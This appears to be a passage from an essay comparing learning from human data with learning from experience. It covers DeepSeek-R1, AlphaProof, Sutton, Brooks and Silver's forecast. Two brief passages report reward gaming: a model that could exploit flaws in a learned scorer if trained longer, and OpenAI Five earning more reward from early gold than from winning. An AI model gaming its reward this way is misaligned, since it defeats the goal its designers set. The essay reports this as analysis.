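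It is unclear whether human game records count as built-in knowledge or as training data in Sutton's argument. He praises speech recognition systems that learned from huge training sets, which are recordings of people. By that standard, an agent that imitates 971,000 StarCraft II replays is using a general method on a lot of data. Sutton tells designers to leave out theories of how people think, and the replays contain only records of what players did. AlphaStar's dependence on human games therefore does not contradict *The Bitter Lesson* as written. It contradicts only the stricter view that a system should learn without human examples, which Sutton later moved towards.

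Much about these programs supports Brooks. OpenAI's team moved its knowledge of Dota 2 into rewards and scripts, and Ataraxos learned without human games but received hundreds of input planes that people had designed. Google even designed the chips that AlphaZero ran on. But Brooks leaves out reuse. A hand-written evaluation function for chess is useless in shogi, whereas AlphaZero used one method and nearly the same settings for three games, and MuZero's method also covered 57 Atari games. These methods still took human ingenuity, but people could design them once instead of for every game.

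Brooks feared that the cost of learning would put AI beyond the reach of individuals and universities. In games, training instead became cheaper after the first expensive demonstrations. KataGo's training cost a small fraction of ELF OpenGo's, and Ataraxos's a small fraction of DeepNash's. Human ingenuity produced most of these savings, which fits Brooks's argument that it still matters.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

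Games have exact rules and a clear result, so a pattern found in them may not hold elsewhere. Mathematics and programming are a natural next test because a program can often check the answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. R1-Zero then learned only by reinforcement learning, while R1 first trained on a few thousand worked examples of reasoning.

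R1-Zero's training repeats four steps.

1. The model receives a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. It writes 16 separate responses.
3. A program gives each response a reward. It compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code on test cases, and it adds a reward for using the required format. Nobody judges the reasoning itself.
4. Training makes responses that did better than the group's average more probable and the others less so. A small penalty, like DeepNash's, keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

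The size of each correction is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the right answer. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right responses get +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

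That is why the starting point matters. Before this training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. If every training question had that success rate, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.844^16, or about 93%. A network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward for accuracy, much like a program learning to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

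After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, and 86.7% with a method that pools several responses to each problem. Its responses had grown longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often, although it received no reward specifically for either. It may not have discovered these habits entirely on its own, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training text contained much worked reasoning and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but its starting point was closer to AlphaStar's, since both began with a model that had learned to imitate people.

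DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, alternating examples with reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after the next reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
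| Codeforces rating, programming | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would limit what a model explores. The gap between 77.9% and 59.0% does not confirm this, because the examples were not independent human reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, annotators reworked some of them into a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The gap is also not a decline in R1's performance, because R1 did not start from R1-Zero. A few thousand examples raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%, in the same way that Stockfish's network gains from positions that Leela has already evaluated.

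The final models are about level on AIME. R1-Zero is ahead on the Chinese olympiad and in science, and R1 is ahead in programming. R1 received extra training data and a reward for sticking to one language that slightly lowered its performance, so the table cannot show whether examples help or hurt reasoning. A clean test would train two copies of the base model in the same way, except that one would first be given solutions written by people.

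The last row shows a clearer benefit. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read and often failed to follow instructions. Guo and colleagues say they added the examples mainly to make a better product. As in Diplomacy and driving, the programs needed human data to fit in with people, whether or not it made them more skilled.

The method also depends on a checker that the model cannot exploit. For tasks such as writing, no program can check whether an answer is good, so DeepSeek used human annotation and scored the responses with another learned model. It stopped this reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

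### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs as code and a small trusted program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position is the list of facts established and goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the position, and the game ends when no goals remain.

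A transformer with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how many steps are left. The tree search uses a version of AlphaZero's selection rule. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the program has to prove all of them, and the goal's value is that of the part needing the most steps. If one part needs 3 more steps and the other 7, the value is −7. This favours tactics that divide the work evenly.

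Human material enters in three ways.

- The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
- It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library.
- A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. To train the translator, experts had first translated about 2,500 problems by hand.

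In the main phase, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its successes. A bad translation did little harm, since it was still a valid statement to prove or disprove. As in AlphaStar's training, human records stayed in use, with a tenth of every training batch coming from Mathlib.

The third item has no counterpart in Go. Self-play can reach any Go position from an empty board, so a program needs only the rules to generate its practice material. Mathematics has no such starting position, and AlphaProof needed people to supply the questions, even when it found the answers itself.

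Lean is also the reason random weights would have been a poor start. A random string of characters is almost never a valid tactic, and Hubert and colleagues discarded failed attempts, so a network that never finished a proof would have had nothing of its own to learn from. They call the pre-training essential but report no run without it. Imitating the human proofs took about 10 TPU-days, compared with about 80,000 for the reinforcement learning and another 100,000 for the translation.

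| Computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The lower rows include extra training on one problem at a time. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems this way, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and another language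 model had suggested candidate answers where a problem asked for one.

AlphaProof's solve rates started at the level of the network that had only imitated human examples and rose throughout the reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that learning from its own attempts can take a program well past its human examples, but not that the program could have done without them.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
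|---|---|---|
| Rules and simulator | programs that compare answers and run code | Lean, which carries out and checks every step |
| Input features | the question as text | Lean's description of the facts and remaining goals, as text |
| Network structure | transformer, 671 billion weights | transformer, 3 billion weights |
| Search procedure | none | tree search adapted from AlphaZero |
| Human records (in place of games) | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics; 300,000 proof steps; 1 million problems |
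| Rewards and training opponents | right answer and right format; no opponent | −1 for each step; no opponent |

### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use both systems as evidence for a forecast about AI. They divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero learned by trial and error in closed worlds with exact rewards. In the era of human data, language models learned from text and could attempt a wide range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton think programs lost the ability to discover their own knowledge. They predict that in the coming era of experience, agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data.

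They argue against relying on human data because the supply of high-quality text that can still improve a strong system is running out, and because imitation cannot go beyond what people already know. They imagine an agent trained on human thinking from 1,000 years ago. It would have explained physical events in religious terms, and only experiments on the real world could have corrected it.

This argument is strong against stopping at imitation but weaker against starting with it. AlphaGo's self-play policy, AlphaProof and R1-Zero all started from human data and then improved greatly on imitation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AlphaProof saw human proofs first and that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of learning. But they also list StarCraft II among the games that programs mastered through self-play, without mentioning that the version of AlphaStar trained without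 human data lost to nearly every opponent.

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would need rewards from the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, instead of a person's opinion of each answer. A game has one result that everyone accepts, but a goal like better health has many partial measures. Partial measures can mislead an agent even in a game. In OpenAI Five, a hero's early gold could earn more reward than winning until the programmers adjusted the rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose and correct the combination of signals through feedback. If that works, human knowledge would enter through the reward, which is close to what Brooks had predicted.

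### Where the argument stood at the end of 2026

Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and that three of its September hires had worked on AlphaStar. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer. It had no product in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and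 How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

The strongest public systems in December 2026 are still language models that learn first from human text and then by reinforcement learning. No system that began reinforcement learning from random weights has come close to their range of tasks. The results above suggest why. A model trained on human text can already solve some problems, so it earns rewards from the start of reinforcement learning. It has also learned what people mean by a request and what they consider a good answer, which it would not learn from a simulator. Imitation also takes few resources where human records already exist.

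These are reasons to start from human text, but they don't settle whether it limits a system later. AlphaGo Master suggests that any such limit can be very high. However, self-play could correct Master's human habits because the rules of Go gave a reliable result for each of millions of games, and most of the world lacks such results. Sutton and Javed argue that the real world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning after it leaves one. That complexity also makes their own programme hard. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, while the health assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine would wait months to find out whether its advice had worked.
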